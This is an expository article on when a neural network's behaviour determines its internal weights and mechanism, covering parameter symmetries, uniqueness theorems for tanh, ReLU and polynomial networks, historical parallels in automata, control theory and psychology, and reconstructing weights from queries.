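# When matching a neural network's behaviour does not recover its internal mechanism

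## What would it mean for behaviour to reveal mechanism?

A system's behaviour is the output it gives for each input. Its mechanism is the set of intermediate quantities it computes and how they cause the output. Engineers often train one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, and the copy can be very accurate. Whether one can conclude that the copy also works the way the original does depends on what else one knows about the two networks and how much of the mechanism one wants to recover.

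For example, two different circuits can compute exclusive or (XOR), which equals 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs, a and b, is 1. The first, which we call the exclusion circuit, computes (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b). It takes the cases with at least one input on and excludes the case with both on. The second, which we call the case circuit, computes (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b). It checks separately for each of the two cases where only one input is on.

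| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | Output of either circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An observer of inputs and outputs sees only the outer columns, which are identical for the two circuits. In the inner columns, the exclusion circuit has the same pair of intermediate values for the inputs 01 and 10, so the rest of the circuit cannot distinguish them. The case circuit has different intermediate values for 01 and 10, but the same values for 00 and 11. Renaming the intermediate values therefore cannot turn one circuit into the other.

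Someone who can hold an inner wire at a fixed value can tell the two circuits apart. Holding "a AND b" at 0 in the exclusion circuit makes it compute plain OR, which is wrong only for 11. Holding "a AND NOT b" at 0 in the case circuit makes it wrong only for 10. Each circuit has two inner wires, and each wire can be held at 0 or 1. Under these interventions, the exclusion circuit computes OR, NOT (a AND b), or a constant 0, while the case circuit computes "only a", "only b", or a constant 1. The two lists share no function, so one intervention and a run through the four inputs are enough to identify the circuit.

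### Networks, teachers and students

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results along with another number called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function, the activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training usually starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones.

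Two hidden ReLU neurons are enough for XOR, and again there is more than one way to do it:

- the counting network: output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)
- the difference network: output = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

The counting network resembles the exclusion circuit. One of its neurons counts the active inputs, the other responds only when both are on, and the output layer subtracts. The difference network resembles the case circuit. Both networks give XOR on the four binary inputs, but when a = b = 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

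For this reason, we have to specify a domain when we call two networks functionally equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input in that domain. These networks are functionally equivalent on the four binary inputs but not on the real plane. Agreement on a test set is weaker still, since a test set is usually a sample from a much larger domain.

With its biases included, a network of this shape has nine adjustable numbers. Each setting of them is a point in a nine-dimensional space, and the architecture maps many different points to the same function. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the function unchanged. One symmetry swaps two hidden neurons together with all their connections. Another doubles the weights and bias going into a neuron and halves the weights coming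 out, which works because doubling a ReLU's input doubles its output. All the weight settings that compute one function form its equivalence class. A property of the network is identifiable if the available evidence determines it up to a stated set of harmless changes, such as swaps and rescalings.

In the teacher-student setting, a student network learns to match the outputs of a teacher network. Theorists like this setting because they can choose the teacher's weights and then check whether the student has recovered them. In industry, the teacher may be a large language model and the student a cheaper one, and the training is called distillation.

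This matters in practice when a student model is trained to copy a teacher. Safety testers may have spent months working out which of the teacher's components produce a dangerous ability. Part of that work carries over if the student shares the mechanism. If the student shares only the teacher's answers to the training prompts, the testers have much less evidence for predicting how it will respond to new kinds of prompts.

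### What a copy might share

"Behaviour reveals mechanism" can mean several things, and the evidence may settle one of them while leaving the rest open. On the most demanding reading, it means that the teacher's weights can be recovered from its outputs alone, up to swaps and rescalings. Another reading concerns representations, the vectors of internal activations that a network produces for each input at a given layer. The counting and difference networks differ in which inputs they represent alike, since the counting network gives 01 and 10 the same hidden vector and the difference network does not.

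One can also ask about the algorithm, meaning the sequence of steps described at a level that many weight settings share. Splitting each hidden neuron of the difference network into two half-strength copies changes the weights and the hidden vectors but not, on any reasonable account, the algorithm. Finally, one can ask how the network will respond to untested inputs. The answer is a prediction about behaviour rather than a fact about structure, and it is often what a tester most wants to know.

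These kinds of knowledge can't all be ranked from weakest to strongest. The weights and architecture together determine everything else. But knowing a network's function on all inputs, which answers every question about untested inputs, can still leave its algorithm unknown, and two networks that run the same algorithm on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones.

Networks that behave alike can look different in their weights but similar in their internal dynamics. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) from different random starts to predict a four-state random process. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, but their weights had almost nothing in common by cosine similarity, a measure of whether two lists of numbers point the same way. Yet in each network,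 a three-dimensional part of the 64-dimensional hidden state was enough for the task, and removing it cut accuracy to chance. Schiffman fitted a linear rule to how each part changed from one step to the next. The rule's eigenvalues, which govern how a linear system grows, decays or oscillates, were nearly the same in every network and matched those of the random process. The low weight similarity is weak evidence of difference, because two copies of the same network could score just as low if the neurons in one were shuffled. The agreement in the dynamics is more informative, since shuffling neurons cannot produce or destroy it.

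### Where the inference breaks down

Three separate obstacles stand between outputs and mechanism, and they call for different remedies.

One reason behaviour may not reveal mechanism is that many weight settings compute exactly the same function, so no amount of input-output data can show which one a network uses. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out for two-layer linear networks, which have no activation function and compute W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but changes the hidden representation from W₁x to QW₁x. The hidden representation can therefore vary widely. In one demonstration, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden vectors of a set of items trace the shape of an elephant, and the network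 still solved its task of placing the items in a hierarchy.

Limited coverage is a separate problem. If the data include only some inputs, networks that compute different functions can agree on all of them, as the counting and difference networks do on the four binary inputs. Similarly, in the linear case, when the training inputs never vary in some direction, the weights along that direction can take any value, and two networks that match perfectly on the data can disagree on inputs that do vary in that direction. More varied inputs help with this problem, at least in principle, but not with exact redundancy.

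The training procedure also affects which of the solutions that fit the student reaches. A common procedure penalises the squares of the weights. The squared weights and biases add up to 10 in the counting network as written above, and to 6 in the difference network. A student trained with this penalty on the binary outputs of a counting teacher is therefore under some pressure towards becoming a difference network. Whether it becomes one depends on its initialisation and how the training runs.

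A preference of this kind can also help the investigator. Braun and colleagues prove that among the linear networks that fit the data, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden representation up to rotation and reflection. Someone who knew that both teacher and student had reached such a minimum could infer a good deal about the inside of one from the other. Without that knowledge of the training, the outputs alone would not justify the inference.

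### Earlier versions of the problem

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore considered machines with a finite number of internal states, which an experimenter can probe only by entering input symbols and reading output symbols. No such experiment can distinguish two machines that respond identically to every input sequence. Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would have produced the same record but responds differently to some other input sequence. However, if every state can be reached from every other, the smallest machine with a given behaviour is unique apart from the names of its states.

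Control theory has a close parallel. In *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Kalman (1963) asked when a linear system's response to sharp pulses determines its internal equations. Such a system has an internal state x, which changes according to dx/dt = Fx + Gu under the input u, and produces the output y = Hx. The experimenter never measures x. Kalman showed that input-output relations determine only the part of the system that inputs can affect and that affects the outputs. If the system's laws do not change over time, the smallest systems with a given response differ only by a change of coordinates, in which a fixed invertible matrix M turns one state into the other and F becomes MFM⁻¹. This change preserves the eigenvalues of F, so it made sense for Schiffman to compare them.

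Both theorems depend heavily on the word "smallest". Adding a part that no input moves and no output registers to a linear system leaves its responses unchanged, so we cannot use the record of those responses to rule out such a part. For systems whose laws do change over time, Kalman found that a stable system and an unstable one can have the same pulse response. He added that nothing was yet known about nonlinear systems, which include neural networks. Mathematicians have since proved uniqueness theorems for some families of these networks.

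Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s debate over mental imagery. They disagreed about whether people who picture an object store something like a picture or something like a list of statements. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the question, because an experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

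To prove this, suppose a theory encodes a stimulus by a process E, transforms the result by T and turns it into a response by D. Let f be a one-to-one translation, with a computable inverse, from this theory's representations into a rival's. The rival encodes the stimulus by applying E and then f. It transforms the result by undoing f, applying T and applying f again, and it produces a response by undoing f and applying D. Each "undo f" cancels the f before it, so the rival gives the same responses and passes through a matching state at every step. This extends Kalman's change of coordinates beyond linear systems.

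Anderson applied the recipe to experiments in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or a mirror image. In an imagery theory, the mind gradually rotates a grid of filled and empty cells until the letter is upright. In the mimicking theory, the mind stores statements about line segments and angles, and each step changes only the number that gives the letter's tilt. A letter further from upright takes more steps under either theory. To guarantee matching reaction times in general, Anderson had to assume that the mimicking process could translate, transform and translate back in the time the original needed for the transformation alone. Too little was known about the brain to rule out this assumption.

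Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions, and listed among the fallacies the premise that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. The XOR circuits partly support this objection, because they discard different information and so no invertible function relates their intermediate values. But their outputs still agree, so Anderson's translation is only one way to produce identical behaviour, and dropping the premise does not make outputs more informative about mechanism.

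Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour, and strongly equivalent only if they also agree on how the system produces that behaviour. A claim about the steps can be true or false even when nobody yet knows how to test it, but Pylyshyn thinks psychologists do have tests. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, one by plugging numbers into an equation and the other because longer times correspond to more internal operations. Researchers would prefer the second, since they treat reaction time as a sign of how many operations took place.

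That seems right as a description of good practice, but it assumes something about how long operations take, and Anderson said any such test must make an assumption of this kind. The two positions are therefore closer than the tone of the exchange suggests. Reaction times are also little help with a standard neural network, because one pass from input to output takes the same number of arithmetic operations for every input. Anderson always allowed for an exception, "barring decisive physiological data", but thought such data unlikely to arrive for the brain. Anyone who holds an artificial network's weights can read and alter every internal value, although researchers who enumerated the circuits in small XOR networks found that several explanations can remain even with this access.

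## When does a function determine the weights that compute it?

The uniqueness theorems of Moore and Kalman have counterparts for neural networks. Mathematicians prove them by assuming that the exact output is known for every input, then working out which weight settings could have produced those outputs. Whether anyone could learn enough of the outputs by querying a network is a separate, more practical problem.

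### Changes that leave the function alone

Consider a network with one hidden layer of three neurons whose activation function is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The neurons can be reordered in 3! = 6 ways without changing the function the network computes. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the function also stays the same if we reverse the sign of every weight and bias going into a neuron and every weight coming out of it. We can do this independently for each neuron, which gives 2³ = 8 sign patterns and 6 × 8 = 48 weight settings for one function. With n hidden neurons the count is n!·2ⁿ, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸ for a layer of 100. If the network has no more neurons than it needs to compute the function, any small change to one of these settings changes the function.

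A ReLU neuron allows rescaling by any positive factor instead of a sign flip of this sort, so its equivalence classes are continuous. A network with two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons and one output (2-3-1 for short) has 13 parameters: six weights and three biases going into the hidden neurons, three weights coming out, and an output bias. For a typical network of this shape, the equivalence class consists of six separate three-dimensional sheets in the 13-dimensional parameter space, one for each order of the hidden neurons.

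If a network has more neurons than it needs, more choices of weights give the same function. Suppose a network with two tanh neurons has to compute 2·tanh(x), which needs only one. Both neurons could compute tanh(x), with outgoing weights c and 2 − c for any number c. Or one neuron could compute the whole function while the other has an outgoing weight of 0, in which case the second neuron's incoming weights can take any values. A network is minimal if removing any neuron would change the function it computes, even if all the remaining weights could be readjusted.

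Spare neurons also connect weight settings that would otherwise be isolated. Zhao and colleagues report a 2021 theorem of Şimşek and colleagues that adding one neuron per layer to a minimal tanh network connects all its reordered copies. For example, suppose neurons A and B compute the function, and the outgoing weights of a spare neuron C are zero. One can change C's incoming weights until they match A's, then gradually move A's outgoing weights to C, since the two neurons now compute the same thing. A no longer affects the output, so it can replace B in the same way, and B can then replace C. A and B have now swapped places without changing the function at any point.

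Transformers have a larger symmetry in their attention heads, the components that set how strongly each position in a text draws on every other position. A head turns the activations at each position into a query vector and a key vector, and compares positions only through the dot product of a query with a key. Suppose the query is the row vector (1, 2) and the key is the row vector (3, 1), with dot product 5. Let g be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the query by g⁻¹ gives (1, 1), multiplying the key by the transpose of g gives (4, 1), and the dot product is still 5. The same works for any invertible matrix. Zhao and colleagues describe a second freedom of the same form between the matrices that produce a head's output, and whole heads can also be swapped. If all these vectors have length 64, a single head has 2 × 64² = 8,192 continuous degrees of freedom that do not affect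 the function. The function therefore does not determine a pattern found in the seventeenth coordinate of a query vector, whereas a pattern in the dot products survives all these changes.

### Uniqueness for tanh networks

Héctor Sussmann's *Uniqueness of the weights for minimal feedforward nets with a given input-output map* (1992) proves that if two minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, they have the same number of neurons and differ only by reordering neurons and flipping the signs of a neuron's weights and bias. A network of this kind is minimal exactly when every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight, and no two hidden neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, even after a sign flip.

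For networks with one input, the proof starts by subtracting one network from the other and combining terms that match up to sign. If any terms remain, the difference is a constant plus a sum of terms c·tanh(wx + b), and it equals zero for every x. When x is extended to complex numbers, each term becomes infinite at certain points. The points nearest the real line lie at position −b/w along it and at height π/(2|w|) above and below it, which determines w and b up to a joint change of sign. Consider a remaining term with the largest |w|. Terms with a smaller |w| become infinite only further from the real line, and other terms with the same |w| do so at different positions along it. No other term can cancel the infinity at these nearest points, so the sum cannot be zero everywhere. This contradiction shows that no terms remain, so every neuron of one network has a partner in the other.

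Zhao and colleagues list a theorem by Albertini and Sontag (1993) that extends the result to activation functions σ with σ(0) = 0, a nonzero slope at 0 and a second derivative of zero there. Tanh meets these conditions, but so does the identity function σ(z) = z. Linear networks with very different weights can compute the same function, so the theorem must also require some nonlinearity. Charles Fefferman's *Reconstructing a neural net from its output* (1994) gives conditions under which the function computed by a deep tanh network determines the network's architecture and weights, again up to reorderings and sign flips.

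Vlačić and Bölcskei (2021), in *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability*, studied general activation functions. Two networks with the same outputs differ by a network that computes zero, so the problem is to find which networks compute zero. They showed that identities within a single layer, such as tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), account for all the redundancy unless some non-trivial network computes zero everywhere, and that no such network exists for tanh. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, restate the result that the tanh identity above generates every symmetry in tanh networks of any architecture.

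If a teacher and a student were both minimal tanh networks and agreed on every input, the student would therefore be the teacher with its neurons shuffled and some signs reversed. Everything the safety testers had learned about the teacher's components would carry over to the student, neuron by neuron. But the theorem requires exact agreement, and a trained student has at best a small error. Networks with very different structures can compute nearly the same function. For example, 100·tanh(0.01x) + 100·tanh(0.01y) has two neurons and 100·tanh(0.01(x + y)) has one. Both are minimal, and for x and y between −1 and 1, both are close to x + y and differ from each other by at most about 0.0002. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the weights of a tanh network that works in that range can vary almost as freely as a linear network's without changing the function much. In distillation, the student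 is also usually smaller than the teacher. A student that lacks some of a minimal teacher's neurons can never match its function exactly, so the uniqueness theorems do not apply to the pair.

### One ReLU function, two depths

With ReLU, exact agreement is not enough either. Write ρ for ReLU and compare two networks from Zhang and Bölcskei's paper:

ρ(1 − ρ(1 − x)) = ρ(x) − ρ(x − 1)

Both sides clip x to the range from 0 to 1. They both give 0.3 at x = 0.3, 1 at x = 4, and 0 at x = −1. The left side has two hidden layers with one neuron each, while the right side has a single hidden layer with two neurons. Changes confined to a single layer, such as reordering or rescaling, keep the number of hidden layers fixed, so no sequence of them can turn one network into the other. Unlike in tanh networks, the function here does not determine the depth.

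The significance of this example depends on the domain. For inputs between 0 and 1, 1 − x is never negative, so the inner neuron on the left passes it on unchanged and the whole network reduces to x. Zhang and Bölcskei, who work on that interval, call the symmetry pseudo-deep for this reason. On the full real line, the inner neuron does affect the function, because it caps the output at 1.

ReLU networks can also fail to be unique within a single layer. Since ρ(z) = z + ρ(−z), flipping the sign of a ReLU neuron's input leaves a linear remainder z, and the function survives if the remainders from several flipped neurons cancel. They do in this 2-3-1 network:

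ρ(x) + ρ(y) + ρ(−x − y) = ρ(−x) + ρ(−y) + ρ(x + y)

The networks relu(x) + relu(y) + relu(−x − y) and relu(−x) + relu(−y) + relu(x + y) compute the same function. Since relu(z) − relu(−z) = z, their outputs differ by x + y + (−x − y), which is 0. At x = 1 and y = 2, for example, both output 3. Both networks are minimal, because the function's graph has creases along three different lines and each hidden neuron can make only one. Yet no reordering of neurons or positive rescaling of weights turns one network into the other. A change that preserves the function but is neither a reordering nor a rescaling is called a hidden symmetry. This one is a coincidence, because almost any small change to the weights would stop the three differences from cancelling.

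### Rewriting networks by the rules of a logic

Zhang and Bölcskei give a complete list of the moves that connect equivalent ReLU networks, and they find it by translating networks into formulas. In Boolean logic every statement has the value 0 or 1. In the many-valued logic of Jan Łukasiewicz, a statement can have any value from 0 to 1, and the basic operations are

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)
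- x OR y = min(1, x + y)

On the values 0 and 1 these are the ordinary Boolean operations. A single ReLU neuron computes AND, as ρ(x + y − 1), and OR is 1 − ρ(1 − x − y). Conversely, one can extract a formula from any ReLU network that has whole-number weights, an output between 0 and 1, and a mild property that Zhang and Bölcskei call non-degeneracy. An older theorem by the logician C. C. Chang shows that if two formulas have the same value for every assignment of truth values, a finite number of steps using the axioms of the logic turns one into the other. Zhang and Bölcskei use this theorem to show that two non-degenerate ReLU networks compute the same function on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, exactly when the axioms can turn one network into the other. Networks with fractional or real weights need extra axioms for division and for multiplication by a constant.

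Some of the axioms correspond to familiar symmetries. The rule that x OR y equals y OR x reorders neurons, and the axioms for multiplication rescale them. Others reach across layers. One of these is

(x AND NOT y) OR y = (y AND NOT x) OR x

The networks ρ(x − y) + y and ρ(y − x) + x both output the larger of x and y. When x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, both output 0.7, but the intermediate value is 0.5 in the first network and 0 in the second.

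Zhang and Bölcskei compare their method to Claude Shannon's use of Boolean algebra to redesign switching circuits. The two logics differ on the XOR circuits. Boolean axioms turn the exclusion circuit, (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b), into the case circuit, (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b). Under Łukasiewicz's operations, however, the exclusion formula has the value 1 at a = b = 0.5 and the case formula has the value 0. The counting network and the difference network gave these same values at that point, and each formula computes the same function as its network on the whole unit square. The many-valued axioms lack some Boolean laws, such as x OR x = x, so they cannot turn one formula into the other, even though the two networks agree on binary inputs. They do connect networks that agree on the whole square.

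The result establishes which networks are equivalent, but it is of limited help in identifying which of them is inside a given black box, because a complete set of moves describes the equivalence class without picking out any member. The theorem also guarantees only that a finite derivation exists, and that derivation could be very long.

### How often is a ReLU network identifiable?

Some ReLU networks have no hidden symmetries, and for these the function determines the weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers all have at least two neurons has a nonempty open set of identifiable weights. A set is open if it contains a ball of nearby points around each of its points, so weights in this set remain identifiable after any small enough change.

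The proof relies on the creases in the network's function. A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and each neuron can produce a crease where it switches on or off. Neurons in the first hidden layer switch along straight lines (or flat hyperplanes, with more inputs). A later neuron's line bends wherever it crosses the line of an earlier one. For example, the second-layer neuron ρ(ρ(x) + ρ(y) − 1) switches along y = 1 while x is negative, follows x + y = 1 from (0, 1) to (1, 0), then continues down x = 1. It bends on the lines x = 0 and y = 0, where the two first-layer neurons switch. Where two creases cross and one of them bends, the bent one belongs to the later layer. If enough crossings are visible, one can work out the order of the layers and then the weights. Grillo and Montúfar construct networks in which every neuron's line visibly crosses every line from the layer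 before. With only one input, the creases are isolated points that cannot cross, so the theorem does not cover layers of width one.

Earlier theorems proved uniqueness only within a restricted class of networks, without ruling out that a network outside the class computes the same function. Rolnick and Kording (2020) showed how to reconstruct a network whose creases meet certain geometric conditions, which makes it unique among networks that meet the same conditions. Phuong and Lampert (2020) proved uniqueness among generic weights, those that avoid a negligible set of special cases, for networks whose layers never get wider. Grillo and Montúfar prove uniqueness among all networks of the same architecture by counting dimensions. Special weights fill a lower-dimensional part of the weight space, so the functions they compute are too few to cover the open set, and one can discard the weights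 in the set whose functions they do match. Across architectures, Grillo and Montúfar prove the weaker result that each architecture has an open set of weights whose functions no shallower network with generic weights can compute, however wide it is.

The dimension count uses functional dimension, the number of independent ways the function can change when the weights change slightly. For a given choice of weights and inputs, the derivatives of each output with respect to each weight form a matrix whose rank is the number of independent directions of change. Functional dimension is the largest rank that any choice of weights and inputs can give. Rescaling makes one parameter per hidden neuron redundant, so functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar prove that all the architectures in their theorem reach this maximum. For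 a 2-3-1 network it is 13 − 3 = 10. The XOR networks have nine parameters and two hidden neurons, which gives 9 − 2 = 7. The four binary inputs supply only four equations for those seven dimensions, so we should expect a three-dimensional family of different functions that all agree with XOR on binary inputs.

For tanh networks with one hidden layer, minimality guaranteed uniqueness up to the known symmetries. The flipped 2-3-1 network showed that ReLU networks can break this rule by coincidence. Grillo and Montúfar show that deeper ReLU networks also break it on open sets of weights, where the failure is not a coincidence. Their construction needs at least two hidden layers, widths of at least two throughout, and at least four neurons in the last hidden layer. Suppose the layer before the last hidden layer has outputs h₁ and h₂, which are never negative because ReLU produced them. Neurons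 that compute u = h₁ + 2h₂ + 1 and v = 3h₁ + h₂ + 1 are then active on every input, so both act as linear neurons. We can replace u with u + v, which is also always positive, and have the output layer subtract v again. More generally, any invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity can mix the two neurons if its inverse adjusts the output weights, as in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues. Two of the matrix's four entries account for ordinary rescaling, and the other two give hidden symmetries.

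Grillo and Montúfar count dimensions again to show that such networks are minimal. The smallest architecture that qualifies is 2-2-4-2, with 28 parameters, six hidden neurons and a functional dimension of 22. In the networks with two always-active neurons, the extra freedom reduces the dimension by two, so their functions form a 20-dimensional family. Removing a neuron from the last hidden layer lowers the architecture's functional dimension to 18, and removing one from the first hidden layer instead lowers it to at most 16. A smaller network therefore can't compute most of the functions in the family, even though the weights that compute them are not unique.

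The paper's title means that most architectures have some identifiable weights, not that most weights are identifiable. An open set of identifiable weights can be tiny, and in a 2-2-4-2 network the non-identifiable weights also contain open sets. Suppose each weight and bias is independently as likely to be positive as negative. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has two incoming weights and a bias, and all three are negative with probability 1/8. The neuron is then off for every input, so its incoming weights can change without affecting the output. The chance that at least one of the four neurons is always off for this reason is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or about 41%. Similarly, about 8% of random settings have two or more neurons that are always on because their incoming weights and biases are all positive.

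Wider layers make these accidents rare. With 100 random incoming weights and a random bias, the chance that all 101 numbers are negative is 2⁻¹⁰¹. Zhao and colleagues summarise consistent experiments by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in which networks with wider input and hidden layers were more likely to be free of hidden symmetries, and deeper networks were less likely to be. These results may not hold for trained networks, whose weights are not random, and Grillo and Montúfar list the size of the identifiable set as an open problem.

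*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reports that earlier work had shown that generic weights have no hidden symmetries in networks with one hidden layer. The paper describes every generic equivalence for a class of networks with two hidden layers and a bottleneck, and derives an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether two such networks compute the same function. Much depends on where the second layer is active. If a first-layer neuron switches along a line and some second-layer neuron is active somewhere on that line, every generic network with the same function must also have a first-layer neuron that switches there. If the whole second layer is off along the line, the line cannot be identified from the function.

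Gegenfurtner and colleagues also construct networks in which each pair of neighbouring layers is identifiable on its own but the complete network is not, so checking each pair separately can't establish uniqueness for the whole network. They further show that when always-active neurons give a network extra freedom, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps conserves certain quantities, so the starting weights partly determine which member of the equivalence class training reaches.

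### Polynomial networks and transformers

A network's function comes much closer to determining its weights when the activation function σ is a polynomial. *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem to algebra for networks without biases. Suppose two such networks compute the same function. Let p₁, p₂, … be the inputs to σ in the last hidden layer of one network, written as polynomials in the original inputs, and let q₁, q₂, … be those of the other. Then a weighted sum of the σ(p)s minus a weighted sum of the σ(q)s is zero. If applying σ to different polynomials always gives linearly independent results, the terms can cancel only in matching pairs, so each p must equal some q. The same argument then applies to the layer below. The proof for tanh uses the same strategy, but relies on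 infinities instead of linear independence.

Kohn and colleagues conjectured that almost every polynomial σ of high enough degree has the required independence, and proved it in special cases. Later that year, Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, proved the version needed for identifiability. Let D be the largest width among the input and hidden layers. For a generic σ with no constant term and a degree of at least 10D² − 9D + 4, the weights are identifiable up to reordering exactly when the network has no inactive or redundant neurons. A neuron is inactive if all its incoming weights or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if it has the same incoming weights as another neuron in its layer. The result applies to every setting of the weights, not just an open set of them, so under these conditions the minimal networks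 are exactly the identifiable ones.

The result requires an unusual activation function. For D = 3 the formula requires a degree of at least 67. Kohn and colleagues also give explicit examples of lower degree, such as (z + 1)³⁵ − 1 for the same widths. Hardly anyone trains networks with activations like these. Polynomials can approximate ReLU as closely as one likes on a bounded range, which is part of the motivation for studying them, but uniqueness does not carry over to ReLU. With a polynomial very close to ReLU, the two clipping networks would compute slightly different functions. A theorem about exact equality would treat them as unrelated, even though no realistic measurement could distinguish them.

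The theory for transformers is at an early stage. Grillo and Montúfar say that work has started on classifying transformer symmetries. Attention heads have matrix symmetries, so reordering and rescaling are not the only symmetries of a transformer. Kohn and colleagues count single-head attention among the polynomial models whose identifiability is known. That result concerns a simplified version of attention, because standard attention applies the softmax function, which turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and is not a polynomial. A full language model combines many attention heads with feedforward layers and normalisation, and the ReLU results give good reason to expect that such combinations can have symmetries that the separate parts lack. Some theorems about language models concern only the representations in the last layer.

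### Using identifiability to infer structure

When a network is identifiable, a fact about its behaviour can imply a fact about its internal structure. The clearest case is equivariance. A function is equivariant if transforming the input in a certain way always transforms the output in a corresponding way. For example, if a network locates an object in an image, mirroring the image should mirror the location. A network can be made equivariant by making every layer equivariant, but an ordinary network might also be equivariant as a whole without each layer being equivariant.

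Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) show that if an identifiable network is equivariant as a whole, each of its layers is equivariant too (*Identifiable equivariant networks are layerwise equivariant*). Suppose that applying a transformation T to the input always applies S to the output. We can build a second network that computes the same function by applying T before the first layer and undoing S after the last, with both transformations absorbed into the weights. If the original network is identifiable up to reordering its neurons, the new weights must be a reordering of the old ones. For the first layer, this means W₁T = PW₁, where P is a matrix that permutes neurons. Transforming the input therefore just permutes the neurons of the first hidden layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Kohn and colleagues conclude that, for architectures whose identifiability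 is fully understood, nothing is lost by building an equivariant network from equivariant layers.

Suppose tests have established that a minimal tanh network with inputs a and b and one hidden layer gives the same output when a and b are swapped. Uniqueness then implies that each hidden neuron either gives a and b equal weights or has a partner with the two incoming weights swapped, as in tanh(2a + b) + tanh(a + 2b). The investigator has therefore learned how individual neurons' weights are related without inspecting any of them.

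Kohn and colleagues mention another use in model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. If two identifiable networks compute the same function, reordering the neurons at the join is enough to make the stitched network work.

Without identifiability, inferring a network's structure from its behaviour can fail even when the network is very small. For example, a 2-3-1 ReLU network can compute the larger of a and b as ρ(a − b) + ρ(b) − ρ(−b). Swapping a and b leaves the output unchanged but turns the three neurons into ρ(b − a), ρ(a) and ρ(−a), none of which is in the original network. A symmetry in the function therefore need not appear in the network's neurons.

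## Can weights be recovered in practice by asking a network questions?

In practice, an investigator can send a network only a finite number of inputs, or queries, and has to work from the outputs. This is often enough to recover the weights of small ReLU networks if the investigator can choose the inputs freely.

### Reading weights from creases

Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons, where ρ is again ReLU:

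f(x) = ρ(2x − 2) + 3ρ(4 − x)

An investigator who knows the architecture but not the weights queries it at six points.

| x | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 12 | 10.5 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

A few more queries would confirm that the function consists of three straight pieces: 12 − 3x, then 10 − x, then 2x − 2. The pieces meet at x = 1 and x = 4, so one neuron switches at each point. The slope rises by 2 at x = 1 and by 3 at x = 4, and each rise equals the neuron's outgoing weight times the size of its incoming weight. Up to rescaling, the first neuron must therefore be 2ρ(x − 1) or 2ρ(1 − x), and the second must be 3ρ(x − 4) or 3ρ(4 − x).

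The slope at the far left shows which side of its crease each neuron is active on. Here the slope is −3, so the neurons must be 2ρ(x − 1) and 3ρ(4 − x), because the other three combinations give 0, −2 or −5. Since f(0) = 12, the output bias must be 0. The investigator has now recovered everything except the order and scale of the neurons.

Sometimes the active sides remain ambiguous because of another hidden symmetry. For example, the networks ρ(x − 1) − ρ(x − 4) and ρ(1 − x) − ρ(4 − x) + 3 compute the same function, so no query can distinguish them.

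*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) turned the idea into an algorithm for networks with many inputs and layers. In such networks, the crease of a first-layer neuron is a hyperplane w·x + b = 0, whose equation gives w and b up to a common factor. The algorithm draws long random lines through the input space and uses a form of binary search to find the points where the slope changes. Near each one, it finds more points on the same crease and fits a hyperplane to them. It then checks whether the crease continues at distant points on that hyperplane. If it does, it belongs to a first-layer neuron, and if not, it has bent somewhere and so belongs to a deeper one.

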